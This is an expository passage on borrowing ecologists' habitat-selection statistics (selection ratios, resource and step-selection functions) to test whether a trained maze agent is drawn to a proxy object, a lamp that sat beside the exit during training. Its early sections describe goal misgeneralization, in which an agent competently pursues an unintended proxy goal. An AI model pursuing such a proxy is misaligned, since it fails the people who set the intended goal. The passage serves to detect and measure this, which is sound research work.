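# Using habitat selection statistics to infer what a trained agent is drawn toward

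## When does visiting a place show that an agent is drawn to it?

Habitat selection analysis is a branch of ecological statistics that tries to distinguish the habitats an animal seeks from those where it merely happens to be. Ecologists track animals with collars and compare the places each animal used with the places it could have used. Researchers who train artificial agents have a similar problem. An agent that learned by collecting rewards may keep visiting an object that was only ever near the reward, and counting the visits does not show whether the agent is drawn to the object.

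### Agents, rewards and values

The agents here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a guide for newcomers, describes a loop between an agent and its environment, the world it acts in. The state is a complete description of that world at one moment. In a maze, it would cover the walls, the objects and the agent's position. At each step the agent observes some or all of the state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Many policies give each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, the closest equivalent to an animal's track.

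Reward and value are easy to confuse. Reward measures performance at once and value measures it in the long run, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the difference. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. Most training methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

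where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps to reach a reward of 1 can expect 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86; if it needs 17 steps, it can expect 0.84. So a square in a maze may pay nothing and still have a high value, simply because it is close to a square that pays.

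### The lamp maze

In a hypothetical example, a designer trains an agent on thousands of randomly drawn mazes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no reward for anything else. A lamp stands beside the exit in 98% of the training mazes and somewhere else in the rest. The lamp is a proxy state, meaning a state or object that was correlated with reward in training but was not a source of it.

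Such training might produce an agent that goes after lamps because "go to the lamp and take the exit beside it" is close to a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to much the same optimal behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but to radically different behaviour in some new ones. Wherever the lamp and exit are together, an agent that follows the lamp rule gets its reward, so training doesn't correct it. The rule can fail only in the two mazes in each hundred where they are apart. Even if the agent failed both, its average return would drop by only about 0.02, out of a possible 1.

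Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training does not always find the best policy, so they allow for a small shortfall. If the share of mazes in which the two goals can be told apart is no larger than that shortfall, then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as adequately trained. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. When two policies score equally well in training, the network's learning biases and accidents such as its random starting weights determine which one it learns, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

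Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including a video-game agent that ran past a coin once the researchers had moved it from its usual spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the intended one is perfectly specified, and the designer of the lamp maze rewarded exactly the right thing.

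Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to remain competent. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That agent failed to generalize, but its behavior didn't suggest a new goal. It is less clear how badly an agent must do by the designer's standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave "low reward" undefined. Whether an agent is drawn to the lamp is a narrower question than whether its goal has misgeneralized, since an agent could detour to every lamp and still get out of most mazes.

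Now the designer draws 100 new mazes and places the lamp at random in each. The agent comes within two squares of the lamp in 60 of them, and often lingers there. At least four explanations are possible.

The obvious one is that the agent seeks the lamp.

An agent may also visit a place only because its habits of movement take it there. An agent that has learned to follow the right-hand wall and go straight at junctions will pass through some parts of almost any maze, whatever they contain. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Shields are useless once the monsters are gone, but agents with enough varied training still picked them up, at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. Without that comparison, someone could easily have concluded from the number of shields collected that the agents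 were drawn to them.

The lamp may also lie on the way to something else. If it stands in the only corridor to the exit, the agent passes it on every successful run. The lamp's square is then a waypoint, a state the agent seeks only because of where it leads. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues excluded runs in which a maze agent choosing between two objects could reach one only by passing through the other.

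An agent may also spend time at a place because it gets stuck or slows down there. Narrow dead ends can trap a clumsy policy, and if a lamp stands in one, the agent will be recorded beside the lamp for most of the run. This matters a good deal if the designer counts time steps rather than arrivals. One run with 500 steps stuck beside the lamp would outweigh fifty runs that each passed it in four steps.

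Several of these can be true of the same agent, which might seek the lamp in some mazes and reach it by accident in others.

### What attraction means

What separates the lamp-seeker from the rest is what would happen if the lamp were not there. Attraction, in the sense needed here, means that the agent goes to a state more often because of what is there, so that removing the thing would lower the visits. Everything else has to stay as it was: the walls, the starting point, the exit and the trained policy, with no further learning. Write p₁ for the chance that the agent visits the spot in a given maze when the lamp is present, and p₀ for the chance that it visits the same spot when the lamp is absent. Then

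attraction = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the designer deletes the lamps, runs the same 100 mazes again, and the count of visits falls from 60 to 15. The lamps account for about 45 visits per 100 mazes, and the other 15 are incidental visits, which would have happened at the same rate without them. If the count falls only to 58, there is little sign of attraction, since chance could easily produce a gap that small. If the count rises, the agent avoids lamps. Because the definition concerns rates, it does not show which individual visits were sought and which were accidental, but that isn't needed for most purposes.

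Langosco and colleagues computed the closest equivalent in the experimental literature, a baseline for how often an agent would run into their coin if the coin were invisible.

Deleting the lamp controls for most of the rival explanations, because a wall-hugging agent will still hug the wall, the corridor will still lead to the exit, and a dead end will still trap the agent. But if the lamp is a solid object, the agent may be getting stuck on it, in which case removing it will reduce the time spent nearby even if the agent was never drawn to it. Counting arrivals instead of time helps, and so does replacing the lamp with a dull block of the same size. A maze without a lamp is also unfamiliar, because every training maze had one. Visits might fall because the policy has broken down altogether, as with the agent with the upside-down view, so the designer should check that the agent can still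 find its way around.

A fall in visits from 60 to 15 would show that the lamp attracts the agent, but not that the agent seeks the lamp for its own sake. In training, the square with the lamp was usually one step from the exit, so by Murphy's arithmetic its value was about 0.99 while its reward was zero. One agent might have learned to use lamps as signs of an exit, so it walks to the lamp, finds no way out, and moves on. Another might walk to the lamp and stay, even with the exit in plain view. Both could produce the same p₁ and p₀. To tell them apart, the designer would have to look at what each agent does after it arrives, or at mazes where the agent can see the lamp and the exit in opposite directions.

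Saying that an agent is drawn to a place "for its own sake" need not imply anything about an inner life. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when they can view its behaviour as solving some task well, and they say this requires no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. Attraction is likewise a fact about behaviour, so two networks with quite different internal workings could show the same amount of it.

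A designer who can delete the lamp often doesn't need statistics, because that experiment gives better evidence when it is easy to run. But sometimes only a log of past runs survives, or the environment holds hundreds of objects and nobody has yet suspected the lamp. The designer then has to estimate p₀ from trajectories recorded with the lamp in place, much as ecologists have always had to do.

### The same problem in animals

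Ecologists can rarely remove a forest to see whether deer stop coming. They usually work from a map and a series of recorded positions, perhaps one an hour, which don't show what the animal is doing. In their guide *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat-selection modeling*, Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues (2021) make the simplifying assumption that an animal present in a habitat is using it in some way, but acknowledge that it might be feeding, resting or hiding from a predator.

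*Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species*, by Couto, Bouchet and colleagues, distinguishes several terms that people often use interchangeably. Use is the proportion of time an animal spends in a unit of habitat. Availability describes which places the animal could reach and how common each type is. Selection is use out of proportion to availability, and preference is the selection an animal would show if every type of habitat were equally available. The paper compares the animal to a diner, whose choice of restaurant depends on which ones are open and near enough to reach. Eating every night at the only café in a village is therefore very little evidence of a person's tastes.

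Visit counts can mislead when some places are easier to reach than others. In a study of free-ranging dogs in India, *Of shared homes and pathways*, about 86% of the recorded positions lay in human settlements, which covered 1.85% of the landscape. A step-by-step analysis of the dogs' movements agreed with this disproportion. But a dog that sleeps in the village starts most of its walks there, so it would be among the houses far more than 1.85% of the time even if it chose every step at random. Couto and colleagues use the term "false preference" for this sort of error, in which places near an animal's path look favoured because they make up most of what it could reach at that moment. Matthiopoulos (2003), in *The use of space by animals*, proposed correcting for access by using the output of a version of the model in which the animal has no preferences. For the lamp maze, that would mean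 simulating an agent that moves as the real one does but ignores lamps.

The other explanations for an agent's visits apply to animals too. *Corridors or risk?*, a study of large predators and their prey, notes that individuals may select a habitat because it offers food or refuge, or because it makes travel easier. Valle, Attias and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between movement data and connectivity analysis*, warn against reading long stays as a sign of good habitat, because steep slopes or obstacles also slow an animal down. They model the time an animal takes to cross an area separately from its choice to go there. Fast movement through a selected area suggests a travel route, while slow movement suggests that the animal is feeding or sheltering.

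Three families of methods could be applied to the agent and its lamp. The first is habitat selection statistics, which comes from ecology. It includes used-available designs, which compare the places visited with the places within reach; step-selection functions, which make that comparison separately for each move; and null movement models, which simulate movement unaffected by the feature being tested. The second is inverse reinforcement learning, which comes from machine learning and infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. The third is behavioural measures of goal-directedness, which score how strongly an agent's behaviour indicates that it is pursuing a given goal rather than no goal.

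## What does comparing used places with available places show?

The simplest measure in a used-available design is the selection ratio:

selection ratio = share of use ÷ share of area

Suppose the cells within two squares of the lamp make up 5% of a maze, and the agent spends 15% of its time steps on them. The ratio of use to availability is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent uses those cells in proportion to their area, and a ratio below 1 that it uses them less. *Movements, Home-Range Size and Habitat Selection of Mallards during Autumn Migration* applies this measure to tracked ducks, with a chi-square test for departures from 1. It counts everything inside a polygon drawn around each bird's recorded positions as available, because a mallard in that landscape could go almost anywhere it chose. That assumption is much less safe for a maze agent, which has to walk around walls.

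### From a ratio to a function

A single ratio can't handle several features at once. The lamp's surroundings may also be close to the exit, or in a wide corridor, and a designer would like to know how much each of these contributes. Ecologists therefore fit a resource selection function (RSF), which is proportional to the chance that the animal uses a place, given that the place is available. Write f_A(x) for how common a combination of features x is among the available places, and f_U(x) for how common it is among the used ones. The RSF, w(x), is the weight that turns the one into the other:

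f_U(x) = w(x) f_A(x) ÷ (the average of w over everything available)

The division only makes the shares add up to one. Almost everyone gives w an exponential form,

w(x) = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a feature of the place and each β is a selection coefficient. A positive β means that the animal uses places with more of the feature out of proportion to their number, and a negative β means the reverse.

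The lamp example has one feature, equal to 1 near the lamp and 0 elsewhere. The selection ratio is 3 near the lamp and 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, in the rest of the maze. Dividing 3 by 0.85/0.95 gives exp(β) = 3.35, so β is about 1.21. exp(β) is a little more than 3 because the RSF compares the area near the lamp with the rest of the maze, while the selection ratio compares it with the whole maze.

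### Why logistic regression gives the answer

Simple division doesn't work with many features, so analysts usually use logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They label the recorded positions 1 and a large sample of points from the available area 0, then fit a model that predicts the label from the features.

This looks like a mistake. The zeros are not places the animal avoided, and it may well have visited some of them. Northrup and colleagues describe how an early critique of habitat selection analysis made much of this "contamination", and how later work showed the worry to be largely irrelevant. The reason is a short piece of algebra in Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem" for presence-only data*. Pick a point at random from the combined list, and let p be the chance that it is one of the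 recorded positions. Then

p/(1 − p) = [f_U(x) ÷ f_A(x)] × [number of used points ÷ number of available points]

The first bracket is the RSF, up to a constant. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … plus a constant. Logistic regression fits this form, so its slopes are the selection coefficients.

The intercept depends on the number of available points, which the analyst chose. Doubling that number lowers the intercept by log 2, about 0.69, but adds no information about the animal. For the same reason, the fitted probability p has no physical meaning. When Warton and Shepherd modelled records of an Australian tree, the fitted probability at a given spot changed by a factor of 16 when they moved from a grid of 2 km squares to one of 500 m squares. *A plain language review and guidance for modeling animal habitat-selection* (Gerber, Setash and colleagues, 2025) advises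 mapping selection by dropping the intercept and computing exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) from the slopes alone. Standard software doesn't do this by default.

Behind the regression lies a model of how the positions arose, the inhomogeneous Poisson point process. In this model, points fall on the map independently of one another, and their expected density λ varies from place to place according to log λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. To fit it, the analyst looks for the coefficients that maximize

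(sum of log λ over the recorded positions) − (total of λ over the whole area)

The second term is an integral that is usually hard to compute exactly, and the available points provide an estimate of it. Warton and Shepherd proved that as the number of available points grows, whether on a regular grid or at random, the slopes from logistic regression and their standard errors converge to those of the point process, while the intercept tends to minus infinity.

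The estimates can need many available points to converge. For 721 tree records spread over 86,000 square kilometres, Warton and Shepherd needed about 86,000 grid points. With 1,000 random points, which was within the usual range at the time, no coefficient was correct beyond its first significant figure, and the standard errors were 30 to 80% too large. Gerber and colleagues suggest starting with 10 available points for each used one and adding more until the estimates stop changing.

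The lamp maze has only 101 cells, so its designer can list every available place and replace the integral with a sum. Doing so avoids errors from sampling too few available points.

### How to read the coefficient

Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017), in *Relative Selection Strength*, call exp(β) the relative selection strength. It compares two places that are identical except that one has one more unit of some feature. Dividing w at that place by w at the other cancels the unknown constant and leaves exp(β). In the lamp example, a cell near the lamp gets 3.35 times as much use as an otherwise similar cell elsewhere.

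Relative selection strength is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the underlying probabilities are. Avgar and colleagues compare two hypothetical pairs of places, one with selection probabilities of 0.18 and 0.90 and the other with 0.001 and 0.005. The relative selection strength is 5 for both pairs, though only the first difference would matter much to an ecologist. The ratio would also be 5 for an agent that went from one lamp visit in a thousand runs to five.

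"Otherwise similar" here means similar only in the features the model includes. Adding or removing a correlated feature will usually change β and can even reverse its sign. In *The 4th Dimension in Animal Movement*, Signer, Scherer and colleagues (2025) fitted RSFs to wild boar around Berlin. One boar's estimated response to built-up ground switched from avoidance to preference when they kept fewer of its positions. They attribute this to the boar resting in cover beside a lake that was close to housing. On this explanation, the built-up ground was merely near what drew the boar, as a lamp might be merely near what draws an agent.

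In training, the lamp nearly always stood beside the exit. A model fitted to the training logs without a term for the exit would therefore have a large lamp coefficient for any competent agent, even one that couldn't see lamps. Adding a term for the exit would help in principle, but only the few mazes with the lamp elsewhere could separate the two effects.

### What counts as available

The analyst decides which places count as available, and this decision sets the denominator of the selection ratio. Avgar and colleagues call identifying available places a major unresolved problem of the design.

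Ecologists usually start from the four "orders" of selection that D. H. Johnson proposed in 1980. The first is a species' choice of its geographical range, the second an individual's choice of a home range within it, the third its choice of places within the home range, and the fourth its choice of food items at a site. Each order has its own available area, and the same animals' selection can differ from one order to another. *Habitat Selection by African Buffalo (Syncerus caffer) in Response to Landscape-Level Fluctuations* compares seasons at the second and third orders. Between the late flood and the rains, the buffalo's selection of mixed acacia woodland changed markedly within their home ranges (p < 0.001), but did not detectably change in where they placed the home ranges (p = 0.63).

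The same thing can happen in a maze. Suppose the agent spends all its time in one wing of 25 cells, and 4% of that time on the lamp's cell. Against the whole maze of 101 cells, the selection ratio is 0.04 ÷ (1/101), or about 4. Against the wing, it is 0.04 ÷ (1/25), or exactly 1. The second figure seems fairer if the agent started in the wing and never found the way out. But if the agent crossed the maze to reach the wing because the lamp was there, the second figure hides that attraction by counting only the wing as available. The agent's positions alone don't show which of these happened.

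Making the available area too large also causes problems. Fitting an ordinary RSF means assuming that the animal could have been anywhere in the available area at each recorded moment. Gerber and colleagues give the example of an animal with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a collar that records every 15 minutes. The animal can travel at most 1,350 metres between records, so anywhere further away was not available to it. Northrup, Hooten and colleagues (2013), in *Practical guidance on characterizing availability in resource selection functions*, traced bias in RSF estimates to errors of this kind, and found that the bias grew when similar habitat came in large clumps. They recommend repeating the analysis with different available samples to check whether the results change.

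Even when the available area is correct, selection can shift as the mix of habitats changes. Ecologists call this a functional response, and Beyer, Haydon and colleagues (2010), in *The Interpretation of Habitat Preference Metrics Under Use–Availability Designs*, argue that it is to be expected. Part of the shift may be arithmetic. If an agent spends 10% of its time beside lamps however many there are, its selection ratio is 2 when lamps take up 5% of the floor and 0.5 when they take up 20%. The agent appears to go from liking lamps to avoiding them, though its behaviour hasn't changed. *Effects of large-scale disturbance on animal space use*, a study of sage-grouse after a very large fire, warns that selection can change in this way while use stays the same, because it is calculated from availability. *Weather Conditions Drive Dynamic Habitat Selection in a Generalist Predator* provides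 field evidence of such a shift, in owls that used their two main types of land more evenly than the changing supply of them would predict.

We therefore can't assume that a coefficient estimated in mazes with one lamp applies to mazes with ten. A maze designer could measure preference in the strict sense by making everything equally available, which a field ecologist can almost never do.

### The junction that looks attractive

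The most serious failure of this comparison for a maze agent can arise without any subtle ecological effects. Suppose a maze has 101 cells and no loops, with exactly one route between any two cells. Such a maze always has 100 links between neighbouring cells. An agent with no preferences wanders it for a long time with the exit closed, moving at each step to a neighbouring cell chosen at random.

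The agent spends more time in cells with more neighbours. It can cross each of the 100 links in either direction, which makes 200 possible moves, and in the long run it makes all 200 equally often. To see why, suppose that every cell with k neighbours gets k/200 of the agent's time. The agent leaves such a cell by each link with probability 1/k, so each of those moves accounts for 1/200 of the total, whatever k is. The moves into the cell then also add up to k/200, so its share of the agent's time stays the same.

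| Kind of cell | Neighbours | Share of time | Share of cells | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 2 | 1.0% | 0.99% | 1.0 |
| Three-way junction | 3 | 1.5% | 0.99% | 1.5 |
| Four-way junction | 4 | 2.0% | 0.99% | 2.0 |

The agent ignores lamps completely, and removing the lamp would change nothing, so the attraction is zero. But if the lamp happens to stand at a four-way junction, its selection ratio is about 2, and the RSF gives β = 0.71, which an ecologist would regard as quite strong selection.

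Collecting more data makes this worse. After 10,000 steps, the agent will have spent about 200 of them on the lamp's cell, compared with 99 if it used all cells equally. The usual formula gives β a standard error of about 0.07, so the estimate is ten standard errors from zero. After a million steps, it would be a hundred standard errors from zero.

A completely rigid habit gives the same 2% as random wandering. An agent that always keeps its right hand on the wall tours the whole maze in 200 moves, crossing each link once in each direction, so it enters a four-way junction four times per tour.

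The opposite error is also possible. A lamp in a dead end could double the time the agent spends there and still raise the selection ratio only from 0.5 to 1. The designer would then wrongly conclude that the agent was indifferent to lamps.

The assumption of equal access fails here. The comparison uses the spot's share of the area to estimate how often the agent would be there if it didn't care about the lamp, and in a maze this estimate is poor. The designer could add the number of neighbours to the model, which would work well for these two agents but less well for an agent that tends to go straight on or that starts every run in the same corner.

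Random placement helps more. If the designer puts the lamp on a cell chosen uniformly at random in each of many mazes, the effects of junctions and dead ends balance out, and an agent that ignores lamps will spend on average 1/101 of its time on the lamp's cell, whatever its habits. The junction problem arises when someone placed the objects for a reason, which is the case in most environments, since people tend to put lamps where they will light something.

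### Positions that are not independent

The standard error of 0.07 was too small in any case. It was calculated as if the 10,000 steps were independent, but the agent moves one cell at a time, so consecutive positions share most of their information. Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2025) note in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* that ignoring this makes standard errors too small and false positives more common, and that the problem gets worse as tracking devices record more often.

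Alston, Fleming and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating pseudoreplication and bias in resource selection functions with autocorrelation-informed weighting*, approximate the effective sample size as the number of times the animal has crossed its home range. One of their simulated animals crosses its range about once a day, so recording it 32 times a day for 90 days yields 2,880 positions but only about as much information as 90 independent ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so treating all 2,880 positions as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of nearly six.

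The oldest remedy is thinning, which means discarding positions until the rest are far enough apart in time. It is easy but wastes data, and Alston and colleagues object that the usual stopping rules are arbitrary. Their method keeps every position and assigns weights that add up to the effective sample size. Other analysts correct the standard errors afterwards or add a term for the correlation to the model. *Marginalizing time in habitat selection and species distribution models improves inference* (2025) starts from a process in space and time, then averages over time. In a test on caribou in Alaska, this approach gave more precise estimates than other common methods.

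Error bars that don't understate the uncertainty can be very wide. Signer and colleagues simulated animals with strong preferences and kept 1,000 positions from each. When those positions were close together in time, the weighted method often found no significant selection. It did much better when the 1,000 positions were spread over a period a hundred times as long. The animals' preferences were the same in both cases, but in the short records they had visited very few places.

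Northrup and colleagues argue that the dependence is not always a problem, because an animal that stays put has, in a sense, selected that place repeatedly, so every position is informative. This is reasonable for a resting deer but harder to accept for an artificial agent that is merely stuck.

Whole tracks from the same animal are also dependent. Gerber and colleagues argue that the individual animal is the sampling unit, and recommend either fitting a separate model to each animal or letting the coefficients vary between animals within one model. Otherwise the animals with the longest records dominate the estimates. They also note that if half the animals seek a feature and the other half avoid it equally strongly, the average will show no selection. For trained agents, the closest equivalent to an individual animal is one trained network. Running a single network through a thousand mazes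 therefore reveals a lot about that network but very little about whether the same training would produce another network that seeks lamps.

These remedies change the width of the error bars but don't remove the bias at the junction. If the designer takes one position, at a random moment, from each of 10,000 long, separate runs of the wandering agent, the positions are independent, but 2% of them are still at the junction. To remove the bias, the designer has to replace the share of area with a better estimate of where an indifferent agent would be, based on either the moves open to it at each step or simulations of its tracks.

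## How does step selection separate a habit of movement from a preference?

The wandering agent's apparent preference for the four-way junction disappears when the designer looks at single moves. The agent has two possible moves from a corridor cell next to the junction, and it steps into the junction half the time, as any agent choosing at random would.

A step-selection function (SSF) compares each observed move in a track with the moves possible from the same spot at the same moment, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether the available area is the whole maze or only one wing. But possible moves are rarely equally likely, even for an animal that is indifferent to its surroundings. A walking deer tends to keep its heading, and short steps are usually more common than long ones. To estimate a preference, the analyst therefore has to know how the animal would move if it had no preference.

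### The model

The movement kernel is the distribution of next positions the animal would have if it had no preference among places. Potts and Börger (2022), in *How to scale up from animal movement decisions to spatiotemporal patterns*, describe it as the animal's intrinsic ability to move in a given environment, leaving aside any decision about where to go. Write φ(z) for the chance that the kernel gives to a position z, and x(z) for the feature found there. Then

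chance of moving to z = φ(z) exp(βx(z)) ÷ (the sum of φ(y) exp(βx(y)) over every reachable position y)

*Step Selection Intuition* (2025) describes step selection using two surfaces over the ground around the animal. One is high where the animal could easily go, and the other is high where the habitat is attractive. Multiplying the two surfaces and rescaling the result to total one gives the probability of each next position.

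If β is zero, only the kernel is left. If β is 0.69, each additional unit of the feature doubles the weight that habit alone would give a move. The exponential term is the same as in an RSF, but an RSF starts with equal weight on every place in the available area, while an SSF starts by weighting each place by how readily the animal could have gone there next.

### Two junctions

Suppose the agent from the lamp maze has reached many four-way junctions with no lamp in sight. It went straight ahead at 50% of them, left at 20%, right at 20%, and back the way it came at 10%. Those four percentages are its movement kernel at a junction. The designer then looks at junctions where the lamp is visible down one branch, and sets the feature x to 1 for that branch and 0 for the other three.

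With a single lit branch, the formula reduces to a comparison of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

exp(β) = observed odds of taking the lamp's branch ÷ odds of taking it from habit alone

Suppose the lamp is straight ahead and the agent goes ahead half the time. The observed odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1. A designer who assumed that all four branches were equally likely would expect odds of 0.25/0.75, or one third. The odds ratio would be 3 and β would be 1.10, which looks like a strong pull. But the agent goes ahead just as often when there is no lamp, so the fitted kernel also gives odds of 1. The odds ratio is therefore 1 and β is zero.

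Now suppose the lamp is on the left and the agent turns left 40% of the time. The observed odds of a left turn are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and habit alone gives 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 2.67 and β is 0.98. The equal-branches baseline would give an odds ratio of only 2, so it wrongly scores the lamp that the agent ignores higher than the lamp that attracts it.

With 100 independent choices, the standard error of β is 1/√(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 0.20. The estimate is nearly five standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.8 to 4.0. This calculation treats the kernel as known. If the 20% figure came from only 100 lamp-free junctions, its uncertainty would raise the standard error to 0.32 and widen the interval to between 1.4 and 5.0. The calculation also assumes independent choices, and repeated passes through the same junction provide less information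 than the same number of independent choices.

β is not the same as attraction, which is a difference between two chances. The same β changes the agent's behaviour by different amounts, depending on where the lamp is:

| Branch with the lamp | Chance from habit alone | Chance with the lamp, β = 0.98 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Left or right | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
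| Back | 10% | 23% | 13 points |

The model also predicts that the branches without the lamp will keep their old proportions of 5 to 2 to 1, which the designer can check. With the lamp on the left, the agent should go ahead at 37.5% of junctions, right at 15% and back at 7.5%. If it still went ahead at 50% and back at 10%, and never turned right, the share of left turns would be the same 40%, but a single multiplier would not correctly describe the lamp's effect.

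### Fitting the model to a track

Ecologists have no junctions to count. An animal in open country can go any distance in any direction, so the sum in the formula becomes an integral, usually one that nobody can solve exactly. The standard way round this is to sample. Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2014), in *Applications of step-selection functions in ecology and conservation*, describe the usual procedure. From each recorded position, the analyst generates several control steps, each with a random length and a random turning angle, taken from the distributions of lengths and angles in the recorded data. With the observed steps labelled 1 and the controls 0, as for an RSF, a conditional logistic regression then looks for the coefficients that maximize the product, over all the observed steps, of

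exp(βx) for the observed step ÷ (the sum of exp(βx) over that step and its controls)

"Conditional" means the regression compares steps only within their own group, so anything that is the same for the whole group, such as the weather at the time, cancels out. This expression omits the kernel because the controls are already drawn from it, so places that are easy to reach supply more controls.

The studies that Thurfjell and his co-authors reviewed used from 2 controls per step, for snowshoe hares, to 200, for elk. In *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023) advise trying several numbers of controls until the estimates stabilize, much as one would with the number of available points in an RSF.

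The kernel is the weak point, because an animal that lingers on good feeding ground takes short steps there, so its recorded steps already reflect its preferences. Fronville, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning*, point out that a kernel fitted to such steps can bias the selection coefficients. Many analysts therefore generate an animal's controls from the steps of other animals in the same population. This avoids judging an animal against its own track, but Thurfjell and colleagues note that it assumes all the animals behave alike. If they do, they presumably linger on the same feeding grounds, and their steps would introduce the same bias.

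Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, proposed estimating the kernel and the preference together. The analyst adds the length of each step, the logarithm of that length and the cosine of the turning angle to the regression, alongside the habitat features. The choice of terms comes from the shape of the distributions. Step lengths often fit a gamma distribution, whose logarithm is

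a constant + (k − 1) ln(l) − l/q

where l is the step length, k sets the shape of the curve and q its scale. This is a straight-line combination of l and ln(l), which is just what a regression can fit. Turning angles often fit a von Mises distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a circle. Its logarithm is a constant plus κ cos(θ), where θ is the turning angle and κ measures how firmly the animal keeps its heading.

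The fitted coefficients of l and ln(l) correct the analyst's first guess at the distribution of step length l, so that guess can be rough. If the controls came from a gamma distribution with shape b₁ and scale b₂, the corrected shape is b₁ plus the coefficient of ln(l), and the corrected scale is 1/(1/b₂ − the coefficient of l).

This changes the role of the controls, which in the older procedure represent the places available to the animal. Michelot and colleagues argue that in the integrated version the controls have no biological meaning and serve only to approximate an integral. Their distribution makes no difference if there are enough of them, but in simulations with few controls, points scattered evenly over a disc gave noisier estimates than points concentrated where the animal was likely to go.

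The integrated model can also let the surroundings affect movement itself. Deep snow may slow an animal down, and the animal may also steer away from it. Avgar and his co-authors put the slowing in the kernel and the steering in the preference, and one feature can appear in both. A lamp might also have both effects. An agent could pause whenever it is in the light without ever turning towards it. If the designer counts staying still as a possible move, that pause needs its own term, or it will be counted as attraction in β.

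In a maze, as with the RSF, the designer can replace the sampling with an exact sum. The sum adds up φ exp(βx) over at most four neighbouring cells and the option of staying put. Michelot and colleagues found in simulations that using a regular grid of points tended to overestimate the preference, but their grid approximated a continuous landscape, whereas a maze is already made of discrete cells.

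The kernel is also simpler, because every step has the same length and only the direction matters. The designer can run a conditional logistic regression in which each group contains all the open moves, with a yes-or-no term for left, right, back and lamp. For the agent above, "left" and "right" would each have a coefficient of ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and "back" would have ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. These three coefficients measure the habit relative to going straight on. The lamp's coefficient would be 0.98.

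### Walks with a destination

A biased correlated random walk is an older way to describe a mover that has both habits and a goal. It is "correlated" because each heading resembles the last, and "biased" because the headings lean towards a target. *Equivalence between Step Selection Functions and Biased Correlated Random Walks* (Duchesne, Fortin and Rivest, 2015) showed that fitting such a walk can be equivalent to fitting an SSF.

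In one version of the walk, the chance of each heading is proportional to

exp(κ₁ cos(turn from the last heading) + κ₂ cos(angle away from the target))

so κ₁ is the strength of the habit and κ₂ the strength of the pull. This is already the numerator of an SSF with two features. The denominators differ, because the walk uses an integral over all possible headings, where the SSF uses a sum over a few sampled ones. If the sampled headings are uniform around the circle, then by the law of large numbers their average converges to that integral as their number grows. The two methods end up maximizing the same function.

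Duchesne and his co-authors simulated nine scenarios 500 times each. Each run had 120 moves, and each move had ten controls. In three of the scenarios, the animals chose among nearby patches of habitat, so their headings followed neither of the two random walks under comparison. Step selection still performed well in all nine scenarios at estimating κ₂/κ₁, the ratio of pull to habit. Its estimates varied slightly more than those from fitting the walk directly, because the controls are random.

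The same team tried both methods on 218 bison trails in a Canadian forest, recorded as sequences of squares ten metres wide. A trail could continue from any square into seven others, because the team excluded the square it had just left. The analysis included all seven, which makes it very close to the maze case.

Step selection gave a coefficient of 10.2 for keeping straight, 2.4 for heading to the next meadow and 0.7 for heading to the nearest gap in the canopy. The habit of keeping straight outweighed the meadow by about four to one, but the meadow's coefficient was still 13 standard errors from zero. The ratio of the meadow coefficient to the habit coefficient was 0.24 by step selection, and 0.22 and 0.21 by two direct fits. The individual coefficients agreed less well. One direct fit gave 23.1 for keeping straight, and Duchesne and colleagues suspect that six controls per step were too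 few to estimate it well.

These trails suggest a better feature for the lamp maze: let x record whether a move brings the agent closer to the lamp. Every move made with the lamp in view then carries some information, whereas a lamp that mattered only from the next cell would affect very few moves. The bison analysis used compass directions, but in a maze the straight line to the lamp may run through a wall, so walking distance is a safer measure.

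### Recovering a preference known in advance

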